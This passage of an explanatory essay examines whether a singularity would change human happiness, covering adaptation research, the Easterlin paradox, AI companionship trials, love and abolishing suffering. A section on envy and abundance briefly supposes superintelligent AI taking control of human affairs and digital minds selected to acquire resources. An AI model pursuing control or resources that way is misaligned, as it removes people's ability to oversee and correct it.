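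This is more likely for people who can only watch. Someone who had to keep making decisions might find the same two years exhausting. Every few weeks she would have a new tool to learn, or a new rival who had learned it first, and a choice that was right in March could ruin her business by May. Cryptocurrency markets never close, and some traders sleep a few hours at a time for fear of missing something. They may be frightened or thrilled, but they have little chance to be bored. In a takeoff, the owner of a small software company might live like this while her retired neighbour wondered why people were making a fuss.

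People who were bored would still know what was going on. Soldiers often describe war as long stretches of boredom with short bursts of terror, but a soldier who has spent three dull months in a trench still knows there is a war.

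## Do large material changes alter how happy people feel?

Few Americans in Pew's 2026 survey said that chatbots had affected their happiness, but a chatbot is a small change compared with a sudden fortune or a broken spine. Researchers have studied people after changes that large, and whole countries as incomes multiplied, and have often found that reported happiness changed less than most of us would expect. If feelings always return to where they started, even a singularity might leave people about as happy as they are now, as the continuity view implies.

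### Satisfaction, feeling and pain

"Happiness" can mean several things, and researchers measure them differently. One is life evaluation, a person's judgment of their life as a whole. The Gallup World Poll, for example, asks people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best), and to say which step they are on. Other surveys ask how satisfied people are with their lives.

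Momentary feeling is how good or bad a person feels at the time. Researchers can measure it by prompting people on their phones several times a day, or more roughly by asking how often they felt happy or sad in the past week. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, point out that people take their hopes and standards into account when they evaluate their lives, whereas feeling is part of the experience itself, so life evaluations and feelings differ in more than the length of time they cover.

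Felt pain is even narrower. A runner in the last mile of a marathon may be in pain and feel terrible but still be very satisfied with her life.

Life satisfaction ratings could stay flat for two centuries while people suffered much less. A bad tooth in 1800 could hurt for weeks, and a dentist today can stop the pain in minutes. But someone in 1800 and someone today might both rate their lives seven out of ten, because few people think about their teeth when asked about their life as a whole.

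### Lottery winners and accident victims

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of people's feelings to drift back towards their earlier level after circumstances change. One likely reason is that people stop noticing whatever stays the same. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) added contrast as a second reason, since ordinary pleasures may seem dull after the thrill of winning a fortune.

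One study compared 22 people who had won large prizes in the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people who lived in roughly the same areas and 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the people from the same areas, and they took less pleasure in everyday events.

The accident victims in this study "rated themselves significantly less happy in general than controls", according to the original paper, which Prati and Senik (2026) quote in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* People often wrongly cite the study as proof that accident victims soon become as happy as everyone else. The researchers were surprised that the victims still rated themselves above the midpoint of the scale.

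The study was also too small to show much about the winners. Suppose people's happiness on a 0–10 scale typically varies by about two points either side of the average. With 22 people in each group, the researchers could then be confident only of a difference larger than about 1.2 points, so they would probably have missed a one-point rise from winning. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*, 48% of the winners they approached did not take part, and the accident victims were all full-time patients at a rehabilitation institute, so they may not have had long to adapt. Nobody had measured the participants' happiness before the win or the accident.

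A much better study, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020), surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major draw. It compared people who had won large prizes with similar players who had not. Because luck decides who wins, the money is the most likely cause of any difference. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, mainly because they were more satisfied with their finances, and the effect showed no sign of fading after more than a decade.

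The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. The mental health questions covered things like anxiety, concentration and sleep, according to SOFI's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from Stockholm University. Money therefore seems to have had a lasting effect on what the winners thought of their lives, but less effect on how they felt. A survey that asked only one kind of question would have missed this difference.

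People also adapt only partly to some losses. In 2004 the psychologist Richard Lucas and colleagues reported on a 15-year survey of more than 24,000 Germans. On average, people who lost their jobs became much less satisfied and then recovered somewhat, but not fully, even after finding new work. In a British survey, the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found that people who became disabled recovered only about 30% to 50% of the satisfaction they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was.

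Losing a job lowers life satisfaction by more than the lost income explains. In German data from the 1980s that Prati and Senik analysed, becoming unemployed lowered life satisfaction by 0.84 points out of ten, after adjusting for the change in household income. Halving a household's income lowered it by only about 0.17 points. If machines took most people's jobs but everyone kept the same income, people might still become less satisfied. But unemployment might hurt less if all the neighbours were unemployed too, and most were not when these data were collected.

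### Does money make people feel better?

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to an American survey that asked whether people had felt happy, sad or worried for much of the previous day. They concluded that emotional well-being rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no income level at which happiness stopped rising. He prompted working Americans on their phones to say how they felt at that moment, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Across more than a million answers, each doubling of income went with about the same increase in average happiness, among high earners as well as low ones.

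Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with help from the psychologist Barbara Mellers. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they reported that the flattening appeared in the phone data, but only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people. Those people's happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly changed, perhaps because money does little for grief, heartbreak or clinical depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose even faster above $100,000. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because their yes-or-no questions could identify unhappy people but couldn't distinguish happy people from very happy ones.

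Other researchers doubted parts of this account. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the three had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the phone data. When he let the data determine the shape of the curve, he found only weak evidence that it flattened at all. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, objected that comparing richer and poorer people at one time cannot show how money affects a person's happiness. For example, good health could help people both earn more and feel better.

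The link between income and happiness is also weak. Median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale for people with household incomes of $250,000 than for those with $15,000. Going from the lower income to the higher takes about four doublings, so each doubling went with a little over one extra point. Even if money caused the whole difference and the pattern continued at any income, becoming a thousand times richer would add only about 12 points.

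Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much to how people felt as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

### The Easterlin paradox

Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study happiness data, asked in 1974 whether a country becomes happier as it becomes richer. Richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but the country as a whole showed little lasting increase in happiness as its economy grew. Easterlin and others have since looked for the same pattern in other countries. In its current form, the Easterlin paradox is that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but countries that grow faster over the long run don't become happier any faster.

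Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, think the main reason is that people compare themselves with others. If you get a pay rise and your neighbours don't, you move ahead of them, but if everyone gets the same rise, your relative position stays the same. Adaptation could have a similar effect if people also compare their income with what they used to earn. If comparison with others is the main reason, a singularity that made everyone equally rich would do little to raise happiness, while one that made a few people extremely rich could make everyone else less happy.

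In 2008 the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox. They argued that Easterlin had merely failed to find a statistically significant link between growth and happiness, possibly because he had too little data. Using many more surveys, they found that happiness rose with the logarithm of income in much the same way whether they compared people, countries or years.

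Easterlin replied that his critics were confusing short-run changes with long-run trends. Happiness falls in a recession and rises in the recovery, so a study covering only a few years can find a strong link even if there is none over several decades. This matters most for Eastern Europe, where output collapsed after communism and then slowly recovered. In some of these countries, happiness surveys began near the bottom of the collapse, so they recorded the recovery but not the fall.

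Easterlin and O'Connor left out 13 such countries and compared long-run trends in the other 54, using an average of 28 years of data. They found no significant link. Taken at face value, their estimate implies that a country that grew one percentage point faster every year would need 1,000 years to become one point happier on a ten-point scale. Gallup data from 96 countries gave 500 years. Even their largest estimate, from an analysis with looser rules about which data to use, gave about 100 years.

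O'Connor (2026) stresses in *The Easterlin Paradox* that happiness does change, rising in some countries and falling in others, but not in line with their economic growth. In Nigeria, for example, average life satisfaction fell between 1990 and 2012, while output per person more than quintupled by his figures. Life satisfaction rose in South Africa, where apartheid ended during the same period.

The newest evidence against Easterlin comes from Fors Connolly and colleagues, who used surveys of nearly 178,000 people in 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023. When a country's output per person was 10% higher than its own average for the period, its people rated their life satisfaction about 0.12 points higher on a 0–10 scale. They also scored about 0.09 points higher on a measure of emotional well-being, based on how often they had felt happy, enjoyed life, felt sad or felt depressed in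 the past week. Earlier studies had found hardly any link between growth and feelings, perhaps because they relied on yes-or-no questions about the previous day.

The two sides' estimates are far apart. At 2% growth a year, income doubles in about 35 years. Fors Connolly's figures imply that doubling would raise life satisfaction by nearly 0.9 points, while Easterlin and O'Connor's estimate from 54 countries implies less than 0.1. But the European study used only four rounds of surveys over 17 years, which included a financial crisis and a pandemic, so it may partly reflect the short-run link that Easterlin accepts. In some rich countries, including Denmark, Norway and Britain, happiness did not rise with output.

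A singularity might happen within what Easterlin considered the short run. He recommended studying trends over at least ten years, to cover a full business cycle. If output doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. People might feel unusually good for much of the decade and get used to their wealth only later, so both sides could be right about different stages of the singularity.

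Losing things they depend on could make people less happy for years, even in an economy that is growing very fast. When communism collapsed, people lost guaranteed jobs, health care and education along with part of their income. Happiness fell, and Easterlin estimated that output had to grow by about 25% before happiness recovered.

### Satisfied without much money

In Gallup's international surveys, people in rich countries report being much more satisfied than people in poor ones. In the 2022 *World Happiness Report*, no country with output per person below $4,500 averaged more than 5.5 on Gallup's 0-to-10 ladder, and only countries above $40,000 averaged more than 7. This could suggest that people need a modern economy to be satisfied with their lives.

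In *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (2024), Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues tested this in places where people use little money. They interviewed 2,966 people, many of them Indigenous, at 19 sites in 18 countries. These people lived mainly by farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and only 64% of the households received any cash during the study. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and site averages ranged from 5.1 to 8.6. The table shows seven of the sites.

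| Site | People interviewed | Value of bought possessions per person | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western highlands, Guatemala | 70 | $560 | 8.6 |
| Amambay, Paraguay | 166 | $888 | 8.2 |
| Shangri-La, China | 174 | $3,149 | 7.9 |
| Ba, Fiji | 155 | $183 | 7.4 |
| Tsimane' territory, Bolivia | 188 | $141 | 6.3 |
| Ordos Desert, China | 316 | $4,376 | 5.3 |
| Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | 145 | $4 | 5.1 |

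People with more possessions tended to be more satisfied, but possessions explained only about 5% of the differences in satisfaction between individuals. Possessions and home village together explained 35%. The researchers did not find out why some villages were so much more satisfied than others, but they suggest that family, trust and contact with nature may all help.

The comparison with Gallup is not exact, because the researchers asked people how satisfied they were instead of using the ladder. In the latest comparison of the two questions in the same countries, answers to the satisfaction question were a point higher on average. Taking a point off the villages' average leaves 5.8, which is still higher than the average in any of the poorest countries on Gallup's list.

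Other limits are harder to correct for. The researchers chose the sites for research on climate change, so the sites don't represent small-scale societies in general. The researchers interviewed only heads of households and estimated income from a short list of possessions, such as pots, mobile phones and motorbikes. Interviewers' explanations of the scale also varied by site, although this made no statistically significant difference to the scores.

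Results elsewhere vary. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites field studies in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported high well-being, and the most traditional group of Maasai was the most satisfied. But *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found that people were only slightly more satisfied than neutral. Many of those who said they were satisfied gave no detailed reason. People in different cultures also express happiness differently, according to the study, so researchers may be imposing a Western idea of happiness on people's answers.

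Because these villagers live today, their scores also cannot show how a medieval farmer felt, but they do suggest that people can be satisfied with their lives without most of what industry produces. If so, people could also rate their lives much the same after another great material change. But a villager who gives her life an eight may be comparing it with the best life she has seen in her valley, while a banker in Zurich compares his with something quite different.

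### The same answer on a longer ladder

People's standards can also change over time. Suppose we could measure how good a woman's life is in fixed units. Today her life is worth 5 units and the best life she can imagine is worth 10, so she rates her life 5 out of 10. Twenty years later her life is worth 8 units, but the best life she can imagine is worth 16, so she still rates her life 5 out of 10, even though it has improved by 60%.

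This is rescaling, a change in what people mean by a given score. Hedonic adaptation could produce the same two answers if her feelings rose for a while and then went back to 5. With rescaling, she feels better than before but scores herself more strictly, while with adaptation she feels no better. We cannot tell from the scores alone which has happened.

Prati and Senik tried to get around this by using people's memories. If the woman now rates her life of twenty years ago, she will use her new, longer ladder and place that life 5/16 of the way up, or at about 3.1 out of 10. At the time she rated it 5. Dividing 5 by 3.1 shows that her new ladder is 1.6 times as long as the old one, and multiplying her present score by 1.6 gives the true value, 8.

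In 1959 Americans put themselves at 6.58 on the ladder on average. In 1964 another sample put themselves at 6.81, but rated their lives five years earlier at only 5.92. Some of the gap between 6.58 and 5.92 is probably due to memory. When Prati and Senik surveyed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, people remembered being 0.12 points less satisfied than they had reported. With this corrected, the ladder seems to have become about 9% longer between 1959 and 1964.

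Repeating the calculation up to 2008 makes the ladder 2.42 times as long as in 1959, which would put the average American at about 17 on the original ten-step ladder. Output per person nearly tripled over the same period, so on this reading Americans' satisfaction grew almost as fast, and the Easterlin paradox disappears. In a second version, where the whole ladder moves up without getting longer, satisfaction still roughly doubled.

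Prati and Senik's calculation that Americans became twice as satisfied assumes that people never adapt, just as the usual reading of flat scores assumes that they never rescale. They consider both assumptions "implausibly extreme" and expect the truth to lie in between.

Easterlin thought instead that people rate their past so low because they remember what they had, not how they felt. Someone who remembers a cramped flat with no telephone may decide she must have been unhappy there, because she would be unhappy there now. If he is right, the woman in the example felt like a 5 twenty years ago, and her 3.1 is a mistake.

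### Do people's standards really change?

When Prati and Senik asked Americans directly, 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, 38% said it was about the same, and 20% said it was lower. This suggests that many people's standards change, but it doesn't show by how much, or whether people think about those standards when they answer a survey.

People in Britain also said whether they were more or less satisfied than a year before. Their answers correlated more strongly with the corrected scores (0.53 to 0.60) than with the raw ones (0.34). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people rated their past and compared it with the present in the same survey. Someone who misremembered the previous year as miserable would probably answer both questions wrongly.

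Reported life satisfaction does not always fall in hard times. In France, 2020 was one of the best years on record for life satisfaction, although people spent part of it in lockdown. In Ukraine, the average score was the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But Ukrainians surveyed in 2023 gave their lives of five years earlier a much higher rating than their present ones. Prati and Senik calculate that their satisfaction had fallen by almost two steps on the 2018 ladder.

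Perhaps Ukrainians had adapted to the war and now remembered peace as better than it felt at the time. Each survey also sampled different people, and the second could not include those who had fled the country. But a war that made no difference to how Ukrainians felt is hard to believe. If a score can stay flat even though a war has made people feel worse, it could also fail to reflect a large improvement.

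But rescaling may be smaller over an ordinary stretch of life than the American figures suggest. *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study by Prati and Senik in which Germans saw nine pictures of how satisfaction might change over time and picked the one most like their own lives. Their choices matched the scores they had given over the years surprisingly well. If their ladders had become much longer, many people with flat scores should have picked a rising line.

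### What would the nurse's seven mean?

The nurse who rated her life a seven out of ten both before and after a medical revolution may have felt the same each time, or she may have felt much better and raised her standards. The question may also have been too crude to detect a change. Because the scale stops at ten, she could not have reported that her life had become twice as good, and both times she may have been thinking about her quarrel with her sister instead of her life as a whole.

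To find out which it was, a researcher could ask her to rate her old life again, and prompt her on her phone to report how she feels during ordinary days. Neither method would settle the question, because she may misremember her old life, and her idea of feeling "very good" may have changed too. It would also help to ask about particular experiences, such as how many hours she spent in pain that week or how many nights she lay awake. Her standards would affect these answers less, though what she counts as pain might also have changed.

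Even perfect surveys of people today might be a poor guide to a singularity. Lottery winners still get ill and grow old, and most of the people around them still have to work. The American figures cover a near tripling of output per person, not a thousandfold increase. They cannot show how people would feel if nobody had to work or doctors could cure almost every disease.

Everyone in these studies also had an unaltered human brain, and adaptation depends partly on how that brain works. For example, an overstimulated brain can reduce its number of receptors for dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. Technologies that act directly on feeling might change this response and stop people from getting used to pleasure, or make them get used to pain much faster. A digital mind might not adapt at all unless somebody built it to.

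## Would love, conflict and suffering remain?

Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, because people will "still love their families", make things, play games and swim in lakes. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that people did all of this in 1000 BCE too, and plausibly in 100,000 BCE. He thought Altman was saying little more than that people would be alive in the 2030s.

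This is a weak test of whether two periods are alike. But it also supports the continuity view, because love and play have already survived farming, cities and factories. The bigger problem is that Altman's list leaves out so much. In 1000 BCE, roughly half of children died before they grew up. A woman could love her family and swim in lakes, and still bury three of her six children. Love, conflict and suffering could therefore have quite different futures.

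The answer depends largely on what the new technology changes. It could change people's circumstances, such as what they own and what they die of, without changing the people themselves. It could change whom they spend time with. Or it could change their brains, and so how everything feels to them.

### The same people in a richer world

The case that love, conflict and suffering would remain is strongest if technology leaves the brain alone, because evolution changes emotions slowly. About 120 generations separate us from 1000 BCE, while a twenty-year singularity would last less than one. Anyone who went through it with an unaltered brain could still fall in love, get jealous and grieve. Altman adds that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and do not care very much about machines.

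But the ability to feel an emotion doesn't determine how often someone feels it. Parents today can grieve for a dead child as deeply as parents did in 1000 BCE, but most parents in rich countries never have to, because fewer than one child in a hundred dies there. Because humans evolve slowly, they could still suffer after a singularity, but that doesn't mean they would.

Some things also stay scarce no matter how rich people become. In a town of 1,000 people, only one can be the richest. If everyone's wealth doubles, the house with the best view costs twice as much and goes to the same buyer. As long as people care about rank, they will have something to compete for, and most will not win.

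Other activities may stay human because people want a person to do them. Zvi gives the example of chess, where machines first lost to people and then beat them. For a short time a person working with a machine could still beat a machine alone, but now the person adds nothing. People still play one another, and a player who took a machine's advice would spoil the game. Zvi does not find this very reassuring, because he expects AI to do everything better except things that only count if a human does them. How familiar daily life remained would then depend on how much of it consists of such things, which don't include kidney operations but probably do include wedding speeches.

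The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that even superintelligent machines might leave large parts of life alone. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, he distinguished "Dominant AI", which takes control of every area where people care about being in control, from "Limited AI", which does not. Very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's lives, and Nielsen gave the example of Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. They may also want different resources. Nielsen's extreme example was bacteria, which he said have as good a claim as humans to be the dominant species on Earth, because the two mostly dominate different things. With Limited AI, parts of human life would go on much as before, and people would be as predictable or unpredictable in them as they are now.

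The example of bacteria is only partly encouraging, because people ignore most bacteria but use antibiotics to kill the ones that cause disease. Nielsen's scenario needs machines that either do not compete with people for land and energy or care enough about people to hold back.

### Envy and abundance

Gregory Benford argued that conflict would survive because "envy is eternal". Envy requires only that somebody else has more, so making everyone richer does not remove it.

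The Australian writer Damien Broderick, another of the 1998 commentators, was more hopeful. He thought that over three million years on the plains of Africa, people had learned both to love one another and to fear strangers, guard their food and kill their enemies. But he suggested that a singularity, which he called "the Spike", might make some of the hostile rules pointless. Nobody would need to steal goods they could make in a "matter-compiler", a machine that builds objects to order. People might also be able to escape disease and death by rewriting their DNA.

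Benford and Broderick can both be right, because people fight over different kinds of things. Broderick's argument works for goods that a machine can copy. With a matter-compiler, for example, nobody would need to steal a bicycle. But the machine could not make a second copy of a hill that two religions consider holy or a woman whom two men want to marry, and it could not put two rivals in charge of the same country. Benford's argument therefore still works for rank, power and particular people.

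Even the abundance might not last. Hutter argued that digital minds would quickly use up any amount of computing power. Software can copy itself, and a population of digital minds that doubled every month would use up a thousandfold increase in computing power in ten months.

Hutter also expected competition to favor digital minds that want to acquire resources, because they will get more resources and so leave more copies. Suppose 1% of a digital population cares about acquiring resources, and this group multiplies 10% faster than the rest in each generation. Even if nobody becomes greedier, the group will make up about half the population after 48 generations and 99% after 97.

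Conflict among digital minds need not mean war. Hutter noted that economic competition has mostly replaced war among humans because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides, and he expected digital minds to limit their hostility when it suited them. He thought their world would be neither heaven nor hell. He expected them to "like" fighting over resources, with the winners enjoying it and the losers hating it, much as they do now.

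His argument applies only if there are many separate minds that are free to multiply. He acknowledged that a single world government might replace competition with cooperation, though perhaps only by giving up privacy and severely limiting freedom. A world might also contain just one mind, which would have nobody to envy. So whether conflict survives among digital minds depends more on whether anyone can stop them from copying themselves than on how much they have.

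### Loving a machine

Love could change without any change to the brain if people began to love machines instead of each other. Altman's remark that people do not care much about machines already looks doubtful. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and about 4% did so every day.

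In one of the first large trials of how chatbot use affects people, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to type or speak, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. On average, people became slightly less lonely over the month but spent less time with other people. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally.

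The trial cannot show that heavy use made people lonely, because the participants chose how long to talk. People who were having a bad month may have talked more. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the small average changes may have come from the holidays or the weather.

Kirk and colleagues got around part of this problem by controlling how friendly the AI was. They adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned each person one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four points. People who had a warm version also felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month.

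Nearly a quarter of the participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Psychologists call this a separation of "wanting" from "liking", and it also happens in addiction. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person ended up in this group. The warm versions had no measurable benefit for people's emotional and social health. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, which suggests they cared about it.

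Results over longer periods are similar. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to turn to chatbots, and people who turned to chatbots felt more isolated four months later. Chatbot use did not significantly reduce people's broader sense of connection to others.

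Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The difference in well-being linked to chatbot use through less time with others was tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations for someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average. The researchers measured time with others and well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may instead have been avoiding company.

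People were talking to each other less before chatbots could hold a conversation. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports on recordings of more than 2,000 people, in which the number of words spoken per day fell by about 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, a total drop of 28%. If machines replace much human company, they will speed up a change that phones and text messages began.

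Chatbots make people feel better for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to one every day for a week were less lonely after each session than before it. But the benefit may not come from companionship. Dunn and her colleagues randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to a student they didn't know, or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared using the companion app Replika with playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the study had 183 participants, and after 21 days their loneliness and relationships were much the same in both groups.

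None of this shows that love needs a human partner. The chatbots in these trials could not cook dinner or sit by a hospital bed, and most people talked to them for only a few minutes a day. A far more capable machine might do people more good, or it might much further widen the gap between how much they want its company and how much they enjoy it. To tell whether the partner has to be human, researchers would need a machine that matched a human companion in every way except being human.

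### Does love need risk, or death?

Many people choose an AI partner because it seems less risky than a human one. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites earlier research showing that constant availability and uncritical replies can make the relationship feel safer and easier to control. Some AI companions propose marriage or simulate a pregnancy. But users can still get hurt, because the company may change the software or its rules about what the companion can say. After such a change, a man's AI girlfriend could have a different personality and stop role-playing a kiss.

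The dispute over whether a human and an AI can love each other is mostly about what love is and whether the AI feels anything, so a more intelligent AI would not settle it. People can already love a chatbot if love means becoming attached to someone and being afraid of losing them. But if love requires that each could hurt the other and chooses not to, a machine without feelings cannot take part, because only the human can be hurt.

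People could also disagree about whether a perfect partner would be good for them. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concluded that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a person starts in, so some users do well and others badly. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", a superintelligence separates husbands from wives and gives each a custom-made partner. The hero's new partner suits him better than his wife did, and he is horrified. In an essay from about the same time, Yudkowsky argued that dealing with real people is one of the most complex parts of life, and that made-to-order partners would remove much of that complexity.

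Kurzweil took the opposite approach in *The Singularity Is Near*. He wrote that machines can pool their memories, join into one and separate again, and that humans call this falling in love but do it unreliably. Most lovers would probably call this a merger rather than love. If love is partly concern for someone else, two minds could not feel that concern for each other while joined as one.

Death is another risk that technology might remove. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become unbearable. His example was a woman in a play by Karel Čapek who has lived for more than 300 years and no longer cares about anything or anyone. On this view, someone who lived long enough would run out of people to love, or at least lose interest in them. Williams assumes that the woman's personality stays the same. If she keeps changing, she may never get bored, but she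 may also become quite different from the person her husband married 300 years earlier.

Love might well survive in a world where people lived much longer, and it could feel exactly as it does now, because people seldom fall in love because of their mortality. Lifelong marriage would be harder to sustain. If a marriage has a 1% chance of ending in any year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years.

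### Switching off pain

People have already changed some kinds of experience directly. In 1811 a surgeon in Paris removed the novelist Fanny Burney's breast while she was conscious and had been given only a wine cordial. She screamed throughout the cutting, and wrote to her sister that for months she could not speak of it without almost reliving it. In 1846 a Boston dentist, William Morton, demonstrated that ether could make a patient unconscious during surgery. Within a few years, surgeons in many countries were using ether or chloroform.

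Anaesthesia stopped patients from feeling the knife without making them richer or changing their standards. They woke up with the same families and the same quarrels, so a technology can end a terrible kind of suffering without changing much else about life. But anaesthesia works by taking away all experience for an hour or two, and nobody would want to live that way.

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, has lived for decades with very little pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) described her without naming her, and Smithsonian Magazine identified her. At 66 she had a thumb operation that is normally very painful, took only paracetamol afterwards and rated her pain at zero. Doctors found that she had often cut and burned herself without pain, and sometimes noticed a burn only when she smelled it. Very hot chilli peppers gave her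 a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent car accident.

Two features of Cameron's DNA reduce the activity of FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. One is a common variant of the FAAH gene. The other is a deletion of about 8,000 DNA letters just beyond that gene, in a region called FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the blood of four other people. Her son, who has the deletion but not the common variant, is partly insensitive to pain, while her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and feel pain normally.

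*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) explains how the missing DNA could have this effect. FAAH-OUT normally helps keep the FAAH gene switched on. When the researchers removed the same stretch of DNA from one of the two copies in human cells, the FAAH gene's activity fell by about half. Copying the effect with a drug has been harder. Companies have developed many drugs that block FAAH, but none has reached patients outside trials. One caused fatal brain damage in a trial, apparently because it also acted on other targets.

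Cameron is only one person, but her case is evidence that someone can feel hardly any pain or anxiety and still lead a recognisable life. She is married, has two children and, according to her doctors, is talkative and optimistic. But one of her hips was badly worn before anyone treated it, because it did not hurt. She also often forgets words mid-sentence. Mice with reduced FAAH activity have memory problems too, so her forgetfulness may be part of the same condition.

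### Abolishing suffering

In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), published on HedWeb, the British philosopher David Pearce argued that we could and should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and throughout the living world. In his view, our descendants would still feel different degrees of well-being, but all of them would be far better than the best moments people have today.

Pearce proposes "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", according to the EA Forum page *David Pearce*. People would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but would never feel bad. He does not want everyone to be equally blissful all the time, because people who felt the same whatever happened would have no reason to do anything. If we could score feelings, with anything below zero counting as suffering, adding ten points to every score could lift them all above zero while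 keeping the differences between them.

| Experience | Score today | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Touching a hot pan | −8 | 2 |
| A dull afternoon | 0 | 10 |
| Dinner with friends | 5 | 15 |

Holding the hot pan still feels eight points worse than a dull afternoon, so a person who wanted to feel as good as possible would let go. If feelings guide people only through such differences, nobody needs to suffer. But pain may work because it is unbearable. If a burn still felt pleasant, just less so than the rest of the day, a person might be slower to move her hand. Cameron's burns do not settle this, because she often had no warning until she smelled them, whereas Pearce wants people to keep a painless warning.

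People who share Pearce's concern about suffering may still disagree with his plan. Magnus Vinding, in *Priorities for reducing suffering*, argues that abolishing all suffering seems risky and that reducing the most intense suffering is more urgent. The two aims could lead to different priorities. For example, a treatment for cluster headaches, which are among the worst pains known, would help many people soon but would not help end mild disappointment.

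Pearce (2026) admits that his original argument had "perhaps excessive confidence" about how fast civilisation would change, though he thinks the case for it is now stronger. He used to believe the main obstacle was people's moral objections, but in 2025 he said on HedWeb that he was more inclined to blame status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. He tests for this bias by asking people to imagine meeting an alien civilisation whose members have always been blissful. Few of us would advise them to introduce suffering. But this does not show that humans would keep everything they value if they gave up suffering, because the aliens never built their friendships and art around it.

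### Does joy need contrast?

A common objection to any such plan is that people could not enjoy life without pain and loss to compare it with. Broderick had a little sympathy for this, since hunger does make food taste better. But he asked whether freedom requires a class of slaves, and whether healthy people are happy only because someone else may die in agony from cancer. He thought the argument sounded like something prisoners tell themselves when they have no chance of escape.

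His examples refute the idea that one person's happiness requires another's misery. They are weaker evidence against the idea that each person needs some bad times of their own. That depends partly on how brains work, and Cameron is again some evidence. She is cheerful after a lifetime with hardly any physical pain, so contrast with physical pain does not seem necessary for happiness. She has presumably known other kinds of trouble, though, and nobody has lived without any.

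Contrast also does not require suffering. A superb meal can stand out against a good one, and in Pearce's scheme a score of 15 would still be better than a score of 10. The objection holds only if people need experiences below zero, not just ups and downs.

A meaningful life may require more than an enjoyable one. If a mother felt only slightly less happy after her son died, we might think she hadn't loved him. If grief is part of love, people cannot abolish suffering and keep love as it is. If grief is only the usual effect of love on a human brain, a mother could love her son just as much, act on that love throughout his life and miss him without agony after he died. A brain scan couldn't show which view is right, because the disagreement is about which parts of love matter.
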